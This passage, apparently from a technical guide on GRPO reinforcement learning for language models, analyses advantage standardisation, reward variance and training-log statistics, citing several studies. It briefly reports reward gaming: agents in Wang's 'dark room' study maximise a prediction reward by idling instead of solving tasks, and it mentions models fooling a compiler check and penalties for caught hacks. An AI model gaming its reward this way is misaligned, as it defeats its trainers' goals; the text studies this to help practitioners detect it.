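The choice between standardised and centred advantages also affects how often extremes must occur to do lasting damage. If the same prompt comes up repeatedly, and the last reward is 100 in some groups and 1.5 in the rest, the sound solution's average standardised advantage becomes negative only when more than 83 per cent of the groups contain the extreme. With centred advantages, 13 per cent is enough, because each affected group has a much larger effect on the average.

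Methods that divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch spread the effect to other prompts. In a batch of 64 groups, 63 of them like the first row and one like the last, the standard deviation of the centred rewards rises from 1.02 to 4.28. The extreme rollout gets an advantage of 20.6, far above the limit for a group of eight. The advantage of sound solutions in the other 63 groups falls from +1.58 to +0.38, so for that step the model learns from those prompts at less than a quarter of the usual rate.

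### One very large penalty

A very low reward has the same effect with the signs reversed. The advantage of its rollout tends to −√(G − 1), and the advantage of each other rollout tends to +1/√(G − 1). If one of the six failures in the original group of eight gets −100 instead of −1, the mean falls to −12.8. The penalised rollout has an advantage of −2.64, the two working solutions have +0.42 and +0.43, and the other five failures have +0.36.

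With the −100 in the group, the update reinforces the five failed rollouts almost as strongly as the sound solution. The model learns to avoid whatever earned the −100 but learns very little about solving the task. Centring alone would give each of the five failures an advantage of +11.8 and the sound solution +14.0.

A much smaller penalty is enough to give ordinary failures a positive advantage. An ordinary failure starts 0.59 below the mean, and the mean falls by more than that once the penalty goes below −5.7. A penalty of −10 for a caught hack would therefore reinforce the ordinary failures in this group.

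*CoRPO* (2025) notes that when a group's mean reward is strongly negative, a failed rollout that scores above the mean receives a positive advantage. This is common early in training and on hard tasks, where most rollouts fail. Several moderately low rewards can lower the mean as far as a single extreme penalty.

### Pooled steps and the dark room

The limit √(G − 1) applies when the mean and standard deviation are computed from G rewards. Software for training multi-step agents may instead treat every step of every trajectory as a separate sample. The limit then depends on the number of steps, so advantages can be much larger.

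Wang (2026) studied a case of this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the main environment was ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Each group contained four trajectories of up to 50 steps. The reward was 10 for solving the task and 0 for failing, with 0.1 subtracted for each invalid action.

The agents also had to predict features of what they would observe next. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. These changes largely cancel over a trajectory, so the prediction rewards could total at most 0.1, which looked harmless next to the reward of 10 for solving the task.

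But the software standardised the rewards of individual steps, up to 200 per group. With divisor n − 1, an advantage can be at most 1.5 in size for four values and about 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in size in groups where every trajectory failed, which would have been impossible if the software had compared only the four trajectories. If 196 of 200 steps get the same reward and the other four share a higher one, however small the difference, the formula for k passes gives each of the four an advantage of √(196/4) = 7.

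Reducing the prediction reward made no difference, because standardisation removes the scale of the rewards. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed.

The four-billion-parameter agent improved at first, solving 34 per cent of its validation tasks at training step 25. Its success rate began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. The largest model reached zero at step 65 and the smallest at step 30. By the end, the agents predicted their observations perfectly but solved no tasks, and they used all 50 steps of every episode.

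A replay of the smallest model shows how it did this. It visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size, and repeated its previous action 93 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent of its actions were invalid, compared with 17 per cent for the healthy model. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to minimise surprise would not stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

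The collapse reinforced itself because, as the agents solved fewer tasks, more groups consisted entirely of failures. Within those groups, rewards differed only because of the prediction reward and the small penalty for invalid actions. The share of such groups eventually reached 100 per cent in the two runs that logged it, and from then on the rewards contained no information about how to solve a task.

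Wang tested the explanation by removing only the division. In a final evaluation on 140 games, the four-billion-parameter agent solved 52.9 per cent when trained without the division and 0.7 per cent when trained with it. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO and no prediction reward solved 42.9 per cent. The prediction reward brought no visible benefit, since centred training without it reached 57.9 per cent.

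Removing the division after the collapse did not help. Over another 50 steps, the advantages shrank to about 0.1, but all eleven validation checks still showed zero success. Every trajectory failed, so the agent had no successful example to reinforce.

Amplified noise alone did less damage. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers of matching variance, success late in training fell to 23 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent for the baseline, but the agent did not collapse. The agents could raise the prediction score by seeking predictable situations but could not influence the random numbers.

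A large pool was not enough to cause the collapse either. REINFORCE++, which standardises over the whole batch, did not collapse with the same prediction reward, though it scored 48.4 per cent against 55.2 per cent for its own baseline. A plausible reason is that the batch still contained successful trajectories, whose rewards of 10 kept the standard deviation large. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs with one family of models, so the differences between the methods that did not collapse are less certain than the collapse itself. Wang also observed the collapse in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

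## Reward variance as the learning signal

Because advantages depend only on how the rewards in a group differ, the model learns nothing from a group with zero reward variance. When the rewards do differ, their variance limits how much the model can learn from the prompt.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, put this limit into a formula for centred advantages. The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that the rewards call for. For one prompt, the length of the expected gradient is at most

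√V × S,

where V is the variance of the prompt's rewards and S is the typical (root-mean-square) length of the gradient of a rollout's log-probability.

In one experiment, training prompts were sorted into six equal buckets by reward variance. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily from the lowest bucket to the highest, while the gradients from the KL penalty and from an entropy bonus, a term that encourages varied output, were about the same in every bucket. If a run uses such terms, a prompt whose rollouts all score alike still changes the model, but in a way unrelated to the task.

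Wang, Gui and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They ranked the prompts by reward variance and did four runs, each updating the model on only one quarter of the prompts. The success rate was 21.1 per cent with the highest-variance quarter, 19.5 per cent with the next, and 10.7 and 11.0 per cent with the two lowest. The low-variance runs also produced reasoning that depended less on the prompt. They call the extreme form of this *template collapse*, in which the model's reasoning varies between rollouts but would fit any prompt equally well.

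### Pass/fail rewards and the rare success

If each rollout passes with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p). It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.0099 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. These are averages over endless sampling. An actual group of G rollouts has no variance at all with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ,

the chance that all of them pass plus the chance that all of them fail.

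For a hard prompt with p = 0.01 and groups of 16, all rollouts in a group fail with probability 0.99¹⁶, or 85 per cent. Another 14 per cent of groups contain exactly one success, and about 1 per cent contain more. A lone success gets the maximum advantage of 3.87. Most groups therefore produce no update, while about one in seven produces a large update towards whatever the successful rollout happened to contain.

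Conversely, 85 per cent of groups contain only passes at p = 0.99, so they produce no update. The share of groups without an update falls to 19 per cent at p = 0.1 and to about three in 100,000 at p = 0.5.

### Variance within prompts and between them

The split of a batch's variance into a part within groups and a part between them follows from a short calculation. Write r for a reward, m for the mean of its group and M for the mean of the batch. Then

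r − M = (r − m) + (m − M).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(r − m)(m − M). Within a group, m − M is constant and the deviations r − m sum to zero, so the cross term disappears. For groups of equal size, this leaves

pooled variance = average within-group variance + variance of the group means.

Only the within-group part of the reward variance affects the centred advantages. If the verifier added 100 to every reward for one prompt, the group's mean would also rise by 100 and its advantages would stay the same, but the variance of the group means could become very large.

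The table compares two batches that look identical on a dashboard. Both have an average reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Batch | Pooled variance | Within groups | Between groups | Groups of 16 without an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.003% |
| Half have p = 0.01, half p = 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 85% |

The table uses the true pass rates. In real groups of 16, sampling noise moves about a sixteenth of the within-group variance into the variance of the group means.

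Within-group variance can also come from luck. Wang, Gui and colleagues trained agents on FrozenLake, a navigation game in which the agent may slip, and varied how random the moves were. Focusing training on high-variance prompts clearly helped at up to 50 per cent randomness, but the benefit vanished at 80 to 100 per cent, where two rollouts with equally good decisions could easily get different rewards. They also prove that the signal-to-noise ratio of a prompt's gradient is at most √G times the standard deviation of its rewards divided by the standard deviation of the noise, where G is the group size. Quadrupling the group size only doubles this bound.

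### The case for dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing a group's advantages by σ scales them all by the same factor, so it changes the group's weight relative to other groups but not how its rollouts compare with each other. The dispute over the division is therefore about how much weight to give prompts with low reward variance.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical defence of the division, which is that it acts as an adaptive step size. The argument uses curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step can overshoot where the curvature is high, so a standard optimisation rule makes the step length inversely proportional to the curvature.

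For a pass/fail prompt with success rate p, the curvature of the success rate is provably at most 4X² · p(1 − p), where X depends on the model's internal features. A step moves the model away from its starting point, so a safe step size must also account for the curvature nearby. Within a small neighbourhood, the bound becomes 2.5X² · √(p(1 − p)), which is proportional to the reward's standard deviation, σ. Dividing by σ therefore suits each prompt's step to its curvature bound, with longer steps for prompts the model nearly always passes or fails and shorter steps for those in between.

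Ge and colleagues derive a guarantee on how fast training converges. Dividing by the standard deviation improves this guarantee whenever the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. With pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and it is close to 0 for many prompts. In their runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average was about 0.11 on easier problems and 0.18 on harder ones.

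The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified model, one correct output per question, and prompts whose gradients do not interfere. The last assumption held approximately at the start of training but less well later. The variance is only an upper bound on curvature. On a simple logistic curve, for example, the curvature is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero at p = 0.5, where the variance is largest. In practice, Ge and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.41 between the variance and a stand-in for curvature.

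They then compared three methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with groups of eight and three runs per method. All three subtract the group's mean. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent.

| Division | GSM8K, easier problems | GSM8K, harder problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the group's σ | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| By the mini-batch's σ | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

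The three methods performed similarly for the first 100 iterations, when most active prompts had similar success rates. Their performance diverged between iterations 100 and 300, as the success rates spread out, which fits the theory. All three used the learning rate that worked best for the method without division, so the comparison did not favour division.

With a seven-billion-parameter model, the result depended on the training set. After training on hard problems, the model scored about 6 percentage points higher on a held-out competition benchmark with division by σ than without it, though this was a single run. After training on a set of which it could already solve 68 per cent, the model scored 85.9 per cent on the training prompts with the group's σ, 85.4 with the mini-batch's and 86.1 with no division. Those differences are within the variation between runs.

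### The case against

The main objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that low variance often means there is little to learn. The earlier argument for Dr. GRPO was that this division gives extra weight to prompts whose rollouts nearly all pass or nearly all fail. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to continuous rewards. They write each reward as r = f + ε, where f is the rollout's true quality and ε is noise. Standardising gives every prompt the same total reward variance. If a prompt's rollouts are almost equally good, most of that variance is noise, which the division amplifies.

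Suppose that a group contains eight correct GPU kernels, all exactly as fast as the reference, but timing errors give four of them a measured speed-up of 0.99 and the other four 1.01. Their centred advantages are only −0.01 and +0.01, but standardising turns these into −1 and +1, similar in size to the advantages in a group of real passes and failures.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with scores from a reward model. Removing the division raised its win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, and from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

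They repeated the comparison with their own method, Darling, which multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much the answer differs from the others in its group. Removing the division from Darling raised the number of distinct answers on a novelty benchmark from 3.35 to 5.49. The win rate rose on AlpacaEval but fell slightly on Arena-Hard, from 69.7 to 68.8 per cent. In mathematics, with exact pass/fail rewards, the division made little difference.

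Wang, Gui and colleagues give the objection a mathematical form. With the division, the expected squared error of a prompt's estimated gradient is at least

(1/G) × (noise variance / V) × S².

This minimum rises as V falls, if the noise stays the same. But V is the variance of the observed rewards, which includes the noise, so the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bound doesn't show errors growing without limit. The fraction reaches 1 when the rewards differ only by noise. The bound therefore shows that a prompt with only noise can enter the update at the same scale as a prompt with a clear difference between good and bad rollouts. For a verifier that always gives the same rollout the same score, the noise variance is zero and the bound is trivial.

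The same paper also reports a contrary result on FrozenLake, where GRPO reached 70.9 per cent and Dr. GRPO only 23.2 per cent. The two were almost level on the three other tasks. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by length, and its smaller advantages may have led to smaller update steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of σ.

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of reward. The curvature argument assumes exact pass/fail rewards, and the noise argument matters most for graded scores that carry measurement error. Pass/fail rewards also limit what the division can do. Among groups with mixed results, σ ranges from √(G − 1)/G, when one rollout differs from the rest, to 0.5. The division can therefore raise the weight of one such group relative to another by at most

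G / (2√(G − 1)).

Ge and colleagues give this limit as 1.5 for groups of eight. It is 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4.0 for groups of 64. Many groups for very hard or very easy prompts also produce no update, and dividing by the standard deviation does not change that. Averaged over many groups of eight, the passes for a prompt with p = 0.5 receive 25 times as much total weight as those for a prompt with p = 0.01 if the advantages are only centred. Standardising reduces this ratio to 18, whereas the theory for exact gradients predicts five. The limit does not apply to graded rewards, because the spread of rewards within a group can be arbitrarily small.

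### Group mean with batch deviation

Lite PPO and REINFORCE++ with baseline divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This avoids amplifying noise in groups with nearly uniform rewards, but the step size no longer adapts to each prompt. In the experiments by Ge and colleagues with the smaller model, dividing by the batch standard deviation scored between the other two methods on all three tests.

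They also point out that AdamW, the optimiser they used, largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient. A shared divisor therefore matters mainly when it changes from batch to batch, and how much it changes depends on which standard deviation the code computes. In the two batches with average reward 0.5, the raw rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so Lite PPO's formula divides by the same number in both. REINFORCE++ with baseline uses the centred rewards, whose standard deviation is about 0.5 in the first batch and 0.1 in the second, so it enlarges the few remaining differences in the second batch about five times as much.

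For exact pass/fail rewards and small groups, the evidence mildly favours dividing by the group's own standard deviation σ while many prompts of different difficulty remain unsolved. The argument for leaving out this division is stronger when scores come from a reward model or a timer.

### Rare correct answers and group size

When a prompt has several kinds of correct answer, an active group (one with both passes and failures) may still miss a kind that the model rarely produces. *F-GRPO* (2026) derives the probability that a group produces an update without containing this rare kind.

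Let p be the chance that a rollout is correct, and q the chance that it is correct in the rare way. A group contains no rare correct answer with probability (1 − q)ᴳ. This includes groups in which every rollout is correct in a common way, with probability (p − q)ᴳ, and groups in which every rollout is wrong, with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. Neither produces an update. Subtracting them gives

(1 − q)ᴳ − (p − q)ᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

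The table evaluates this formula for two prompts. In both, one correct answer in ten is of the rare kind.

| Group size G | p = 0.5, q = 0.05 | p = 0.1, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 16% |
| 4 | 71% | 30% |
| 8 | 66% | 49% |
| 16 | 44% | 67% |
| 32 | 19% | 69% |
| 64 | 4% | 52% |
| 128 | 0.1% | 28% |

As group size grows, the chance first rises because larger groups are more likely to contain both passes and failures. It later falls because they are also more likely to contain the rare answer. It peaks at five rollouts for the easier prompt and 25 for the harder one, so no single group size is safe for a whole training set.

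The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so when the update makes the common correct answers more probable, the others tend to lose probability, including any rare correct answer that the sample missed. *F-GRPO* proves, for a simplified policy, that correct answers absent from the sample can become less probable even while the total probability of a correct answer rises.

Experiments with Qwen2.5-7B show a similar pattern. The table gives average results on mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds.

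| Method | Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

Groups of two changed the model little and preserved the variety of its outputs. With groups of eight, single attempts improved slightly but pass@256 fell by almost 11 points. With groups of 32, pass@256 fell by about half as much. Correct solutions that were improbable under the original model also lost the most probability with groups of eight.

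F-GRPO multiplies all the advantages in a group by (1 − k/G)ᵞ, where k is the number of passes and γ is 0.5 or 1. With γ = 1, the advantage of a lone failure in a group of 16 shrinks to a sixteenth of its size, from −3.87 to −0.24, whereas a lone success keeps fifteen-sixteenths of its advantage. Dropping the division by σ instead reduces the relative weight of lone-failure and lone-success groups equally.

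The weighting raised average pass@256 in mathematics for all nine combinations of three models and three training methods, by 3.5 points on average. It sometimes lowered pass@1, in one case from 38.9 to 37.4 per cent with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Because γ was chosen by its pass@1 on the mathematics benchmarks, the scores on those benchmarks are somewhat optimistic. With the seven-billion-parameter model, an ordinary KL penalty gave a pass@256 of 72.0 per cent, higher than F-GRPO's, but a pass@1 of 37.2 per cent, which was lower.

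### Groups in which every rollout fails

The simplest response to an all-penalised group is to discard it, as DAPO does. Its advantages are already zero, but discarding it also removes the KL and entropy terms for that prompt and saves the computation of an update with no reward signal. Wang, Gui and colleagues go further by ranking the prompts in a batch by variance and keeping the smallest set that accounts for a given share of the total, such as 90 per cent. In a test on Sokoban, this shortened each training step by 26 to 41 per cent.

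With GRPO, the selection raised success on Sokoban from 12.1 to 21.1 per cent but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9 to 67.9 per cent. Wang, Gui and colleagues suggest first checking how much the variance differs between prompts, by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. This ratio was about 1.2 to 1.3 in two Sokoban settings where selection helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where it lowered success by 5 points. When all prompts have similar variance, selection mostly throws away useful data. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold for the ratio.

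Discarding uniform groups treats prompts that the model always fails like prompts that it always passes, although the failed prompts may be the most worth learning. Methods that choose prompts before sampling have the same problem. IS-GRPO, a variant by Ge and colleagues, draws each prompt in proportion to a running estimate of its reward deviation. It scored 87.1 per cent on the largely solved training set, about one point above the other methods, because it stopped generating rollouts for solved prompts. But its estimate starts at 0.5 and shrinks by a tenth after every uniform group. After ten groups of failures the estimate is 0.17, so IS-GRPO draws the prompt about a third as often as at the start. If the model passes a prompt with probability p = 0.01, it has a 45 per cent chance of failing every rollout in ten groups of eight.

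Sampling more rollouts instead spends extra computation where successes are rare. At p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success rises from 15 per cent with 16 rollouts to 47 per cent with 64 and 92 per cent with 256. This takes a lot of computation, since the same 256 rollouts, divided into 16 groups of 16 for prompts with p = 0.1, would produce about 13 active groups. More rollouts also don't help if the model cannot solve the task at all or if a faulty verifier rejects every answer, so someone should read a few of the failures before sampling more.

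Wrong answers alone can also provide a learning signal if the reward depends on the model's confidence, such as the average probability it gave to an answer's tokens. A high-confidence wrong answer then gets a lower reward than a low-confidence one. The update moves probability away from the mistakes the model is most likely to make, which may make untried answers more likely. However, it does not show the model what a correct answer looks like, and it gives low-confidence wrong answers a positive advantage.

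Adding a confidence term to the reward is risky when advantages are divided by σ, because in an all-fail group the division scales even a small term up to full size. This happened with the prediction reward in Wang's household-task experiments. A confidence term is safer with advantages that are only centred, because centring keeps the term's scale.

### Groups in which every rollout passes

Adding a failure from elsewhere to a group in which every rollout passes also creates reward variance. With 16 passes and one added failure, each pass gets an advantage of +0.25 and the failure gets −4. The 16 passes still get identical advantages, so the update does not favour good passes over mediocre ones.

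Larger advantages do not by themselves improve results. Wang, Gui and colleagues tried to increase the contrast within each Sokoban prompt by keeping only the half of its rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent, but it reached 23.6 per cent when they instead selected prompts with naturally high variance. They conclude that forcing a spread on a prompt with little variance amplifies noise. The seven-billion-parameter experiment on largely solved problems is consistent with this, since standardising gave nearly uniform groups more weight and accuracy did not improve.

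## What the mean, the maximum and other summary statistics show and hide

Training software summarises each step's rewards in a few numbers, and very different batches can share several of them. Suppose two runs each produce 1,000 rollouts in a step. In batch A, 700 rollouts receive a reward of −1 and 300 receive 1.4. In batch B, 988 receive −1 and 12 receive 59.

| Statistic | Batch A | Batch B |
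|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Median | −1 | −1 |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 |
| 75th percentile | 1.4 | −1 |
| 99th percentile | 1.4 | 59 |
| Maximum | 1.4 | 59 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 1.10 | 6.53 |
| Share at −1 | 70% | 98.8% |
| Zero-variance groups | 6% | 90% |
| Average within-group standard deviation | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Largest standardised advantage | 2.65 | 2.65 |

The last three rows assume groups of eight, with batch A's successes scattered at random and batch B's in 12 different groups. Batch A comes from a model that earns a moderate reward in three attempts out of ten. Batch B comes from a model that almost always fails but occasionally earns an enormous reward, legitimately or not. The mean, median and minimum do not distinguish the two batches. The largest advantage doesn't either, because a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65 whatever its reward.

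### The mean

The mean is the average reward the policy earns per rollout, and ordinary training tries to raise it. It combines the number of successes with their size, so 300 small successes and 12 much larger ones can give the same mean.

The mean is also less precise for batch B than for batch A. Its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of rollouts, is 0.035 for batch A and 0.21 for batch B. If batch B's policy stayed the same, the next batch could easily contain 6 or 18 large rewards instead of 12, for a mean of −0.64 or +0.08. A rise of 0.2 between two batches would therefore be good evidence of improvement in batch A's run but not in batch B's. These figures treat the rollouts as independent, and the true uncertainty is usually larger when prompts differ in difficulty.

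The mean also depends on which prompts it covers. Suppose there are 100 groups with pass/fail rewards. Every rollout passes in 60 of them, every rollout fails in 10, and half the rollouts pass in the other 30. The mean is 0.75 over all the groups, but 0.5 after a filter such as DAPO's discards the groups whose rollouts all got the same reward. The filtered mean may stay near 0.5 throughout a successful run, because the filter removes each prompt that the model has mastered.

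The mean reward in a GRPO run shows how well the policy scores on the run's prompts, but not whether it can learn any more from them. *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide by von Csefalvay (2026), points out that the mean can peak just as the groups become uniform. It concludes that reward alone gives no information about a run, which is too strong.

### The median and other quantiles

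The median is the reward of the middle rollout when rollouts are ranked by reward. A single huge reward can't move it, but most improvements can't move it either while most rollouts fail. If batch A's success rate rose from 30 to 49 per cent, the median would stay at −1, and at 51 per cent it would jump to 1.4.

Other quantiles have the same limitation at different success rates. The 75th percentile reflects the successes only when more than a quarter of rollouts succeed, as in batch A but not batch B. The 99th percentile reflects the successes in both batches, but in a batch of 1,000 it depends on about ten rollouts. In roughly a quarter of batches from batch B's policy, fewer than ten rollouts would succeed and the 99th percentile would fall to −1. Quantiles computed only over the rollouts that passed every gate avoid this problem, provided the log also records how many passed.

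### CUDA-L1 after training

The mean and the median can be far apart, as they are in the results for the trained CUDA-L1 model. Li, Wang and colleagues trained it with timings from A100 GPUs, then ran the kernels it produced on four other types of GPU. Each row of the table covers 250 tasks, with failures scored as 0. The last column is calculated from the mean and the maximum.

| GPU | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Mean | Maximum | Mean without the best kernel |
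|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 2.25 | 3.12 | 120 | 2.65 |
| H100 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 1.76 | 3.85 | 368 | 2.39 |
| L40 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 1.88 | 3.13 | 182 | 2.41 |
| RTX 3090 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.57 | 2.51 | 114 | 2.06 |
| H20 | 1.11 | 1.34 | 1.81 | 2.38 | 63.7 | 2.13 |

On the A100, the best kernel alone contributes 120/250 = 0.48 to the mean of 3.12. Scores in the lowest quarter are at most 1.17, those in the next quarter at most 1.42 and those in the third at most 2.25, so these three quarters together contribute at most (1.17 + 1.42 + 2.25)/4 = 1.21. The best quarter therefore contributes at least 1.91, or 61 per cent of the mean.

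The H100 has the highest mean, 3.85, but one kernel contributes 1.47 of that. Li, Wang and colleagues take the high mean as a sign that the optimisations suit the H100 well. However, the A100 has the highest mean when each GPU's best kernel is excluded, and it has the highest value at all three quartiles.

The comparison between kinds of task has the same weakness. On the A100, the mean speed-up is 3.55 for short sequences of operations and 2.96 for whole neural networks, but the medians reverse the order, at 1.39 and 1.94. The 120× kernel is one of only 100 short-sequence tasks, so it adds 1.2 to their mean.

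The clearest case comes from an earlier stage of training, after fine-tuning on working CUDA code and before any reinforcement learning. The model then had a mean speed-up of 1.14× and a median of 1.00×. Without its best kernel, which reached 32.7×, the mean falls to 1.01×, so almost all the apparent gain came from one of the 250 tasks.

Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing earlier kernels for the model's prompt. The bucket method sorts kernels by score and picks more often from the higher buckets, while the island method keeps separate populations and periodically replaces the weaker ones.

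| Method | Median | Mean | Maximum | Kernels faster than 1.01× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 1.40 | 3.21 | 126 | 223 |
| Bucket | 1.42 | 3.12 | 120 | 226 |

The island method has the better mean and the bucket method the better median. The researchers found no significant difference and kept the simpler bucket method. This was sensible, because the means differ by only 0.09 and a single kernel can add 0.48 to a mean.

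For ratios such as speed-ups, the geometric mean is less sensitive to a single large value than the ordinary mean. Replacing one 1× kernel among 250 with a 120× kernel raises the ordinary mean by 0.48 but the geometric mean by only 2 per cent. But a single score of 0 makes the geometric mean 0, so incorrect kernels must be left out, and the set of correct kernels changes as the model learns to solve harder tasks.

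### The maximum

The maximum shows the best result in a batch, but it depends on how many rollouts the batch contains. If an outcome has probability q, the chance that it occurs at least once among n independent rollouts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table uses an outcome with a probability of 0.001. Its last column shows the effect of measurement noise alone, assuming that every kernel is exactly as fast as the reference and that timing errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 per cent.

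| Rollouts | Chance that the outcome occurs | Average highest measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 1.07 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.12 |
| 512 | 40% | 1.15 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 1.18 |

Enlarging the batch from 512 to 4,096 rollouts would make the rare outcome appear in nearly every step instead of two steps in five, even if the policy had not changed. A plot of the highest reward so far is even more misleading, because it can never fall. With an unchanged policy and no ties, step t sets a new record with probability 1/t, which gives about five records on average in the first 100 steps.

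Maxima are comparable when each is taken over the same number of rollouts. For example, averaging the highest reward in each group gives about 1.26 for batch A and 4.76 for batch B. This average estimates max@k for k = G, which some methods optimise directly. The average still depends on the group size.

The last column of the table shows why a noisy maximum is biased upwards. Choosing the highest measurement favours kernels with timing errors that make them look faster, and measuring more kernels gives more chances of a large error. Timing the selected kernel again removes this bias, because the second measurement played no part in the selection.

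More accurate timing measurements reduce the bias at its source. Li, Wang and colleagues divided each kernel's measurements into seven buckets and discarded the evaluation if the variance between buckets exceeded 0.005. Otherwise, they used the median of the seven bucket averages as the reward, which one disturbed bucket can hardly change. They also rounded towards 1, so that 1.118 became 1.11 and 0.992 became 1.00.

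### Standard deviations and zero-variance groups

The pooled standard deviation separates batch A from batch B, but no pooled statistic shows how the rewards are divided among the groups. If 296 of batch A's 300 successes filled 37 groups completely and the other four were in one more group, 124 of its 125 groups would have no variance, but all its pooled statistics would stay the same.

The average within-group standard deviation measures the relevant spread, but a few groups can dominate it. It is about twice as large in batch B as in batch A, even though 113 of batch B's groups produce no update. The median over groups reveals this problem because it is about 1.04 for batch A and 0 for batch B.

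The documentation for verl-omni, a version of the verl library that trains image generators, treats a decline in the average as an early warning that typically appears before the share of zero-variance groups jumps (*Training Metrics*, 2026). This is reasonable when rewards stay within a narrow range. When extreme values occur, however, one more of them can raise the average while ordinary groups are losing their variance.

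The share of zero-variance groups shows how much of the batch gives the model nothing to learn from, but not why. verl-omni suggests that a share persistently above 0.5 means either saturated rewards or badly chosen task difficulty. A group may have zero variance because the model always passes the prompt or because it always fails. These cases call for opposite responses, so a log should count them separately.

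The share also counts only groups whose rewards are exactly equal. Timing noise or a small bonus can make every reward slightly different, and the share then falls to zero even if no rollout is really better than another. In Wang's household-task experiments, groups in which every rollout failed still had unequal rewards because of the prediction score. Checking whether each group's rollouts completed the task would have identified these groups.

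### The share at each penalty value

The share of rollouts at each penalty shows where the model fails. That share and the average reward of the remaining rollouts together determine the mean. The mean is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1.4 = −0.28 for batch A and 0.988 × (−1) + 0.012 × 59 = −0.28 for batch B. When the mean changes, these two numbers show whether more rollouts passed or the passing ones earned more.

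Logging the reason for each penalty is safer than inferring it from the reward. Under Kevin's rule every kind of failure scores 0, and under the rule of Mahmud and colleagues a slow but correct program can score less than a faulty one. A separate category for rollouts that hit the length limit is also useful. As von Csefalvay points out, a program cut off halfway may not compile even if the model was on the right track, and the model may learn to write shorter programs instead of better ones.

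These shares can't establish that the passing rollouts passed legitimately. The share of compilation failures falls when the model learns to fool the compiler check, as it does when the model gets better at programming.

### Why the mean advantage carries no information

The advantages in each group sum to zero, so the mean advantage over all rollouts is zero whether the model is improving, collapsing or not changing. Some dashboards plot it next to the mean reward, where it can be mistaken for a measure of progress.

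The plotted value is often not quite zero because software may average over tokens, which gives long rollouts more weight. The metrics function in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.trainer.verl.utils* does this. It is adapted for the Trinity training framework from a function in verl, ByteDance's open-source training library.

Suppose that three of eight rollouts pass with 300 tokens each and five fail with 500 tokens each. With verl's divisor of G − 1, the advantages are +1.21 and −0.72, and the average over tokens is

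(900 × 1.21 − 2,500 × 0.72) / 3,400 = −0.21.

The negative value only shows that the failed answers were longer. A team interested in that relationship can log the correlation between length and reward, as von Csefalvay recommends.

The mean advantage over rollouts can still reveal a bug. If a group contains only one rollout, verl subtracts nothing and divides by about 1, so the advantage equals the raw reward. A clearly non-zero mean may therefore indicate that a pipeline step has split up the groups.

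Manning's textbook chapter *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning* likewise treats the mean advantage as a sanity check, and recommends using the standard deviation of the advantages to check whether a learning signal remains. When advantages are standardised, this standard deviation tells us little beyond the share of zero-variance groups. Each active group has a variance of 1 and each uniform group 0, so the standard deviation over the batch is the square root of the share of active groups. That gives 0.97 for batch A and 0.31 for batch B. When advantages are only centred, the standard deviation also reflects the size of the reward differences.

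### What common libraries log by default

TRL is Hugging Face's library for post-training language models. The table compares the metrics in TRL's *GRPO Trainer* documentation with those in Trinity's adaptation of the verl function.

| Statistic | TRL | Trinity, adapted from verl |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | yes | yes |
| Maximum and minimum reward | no | yes |
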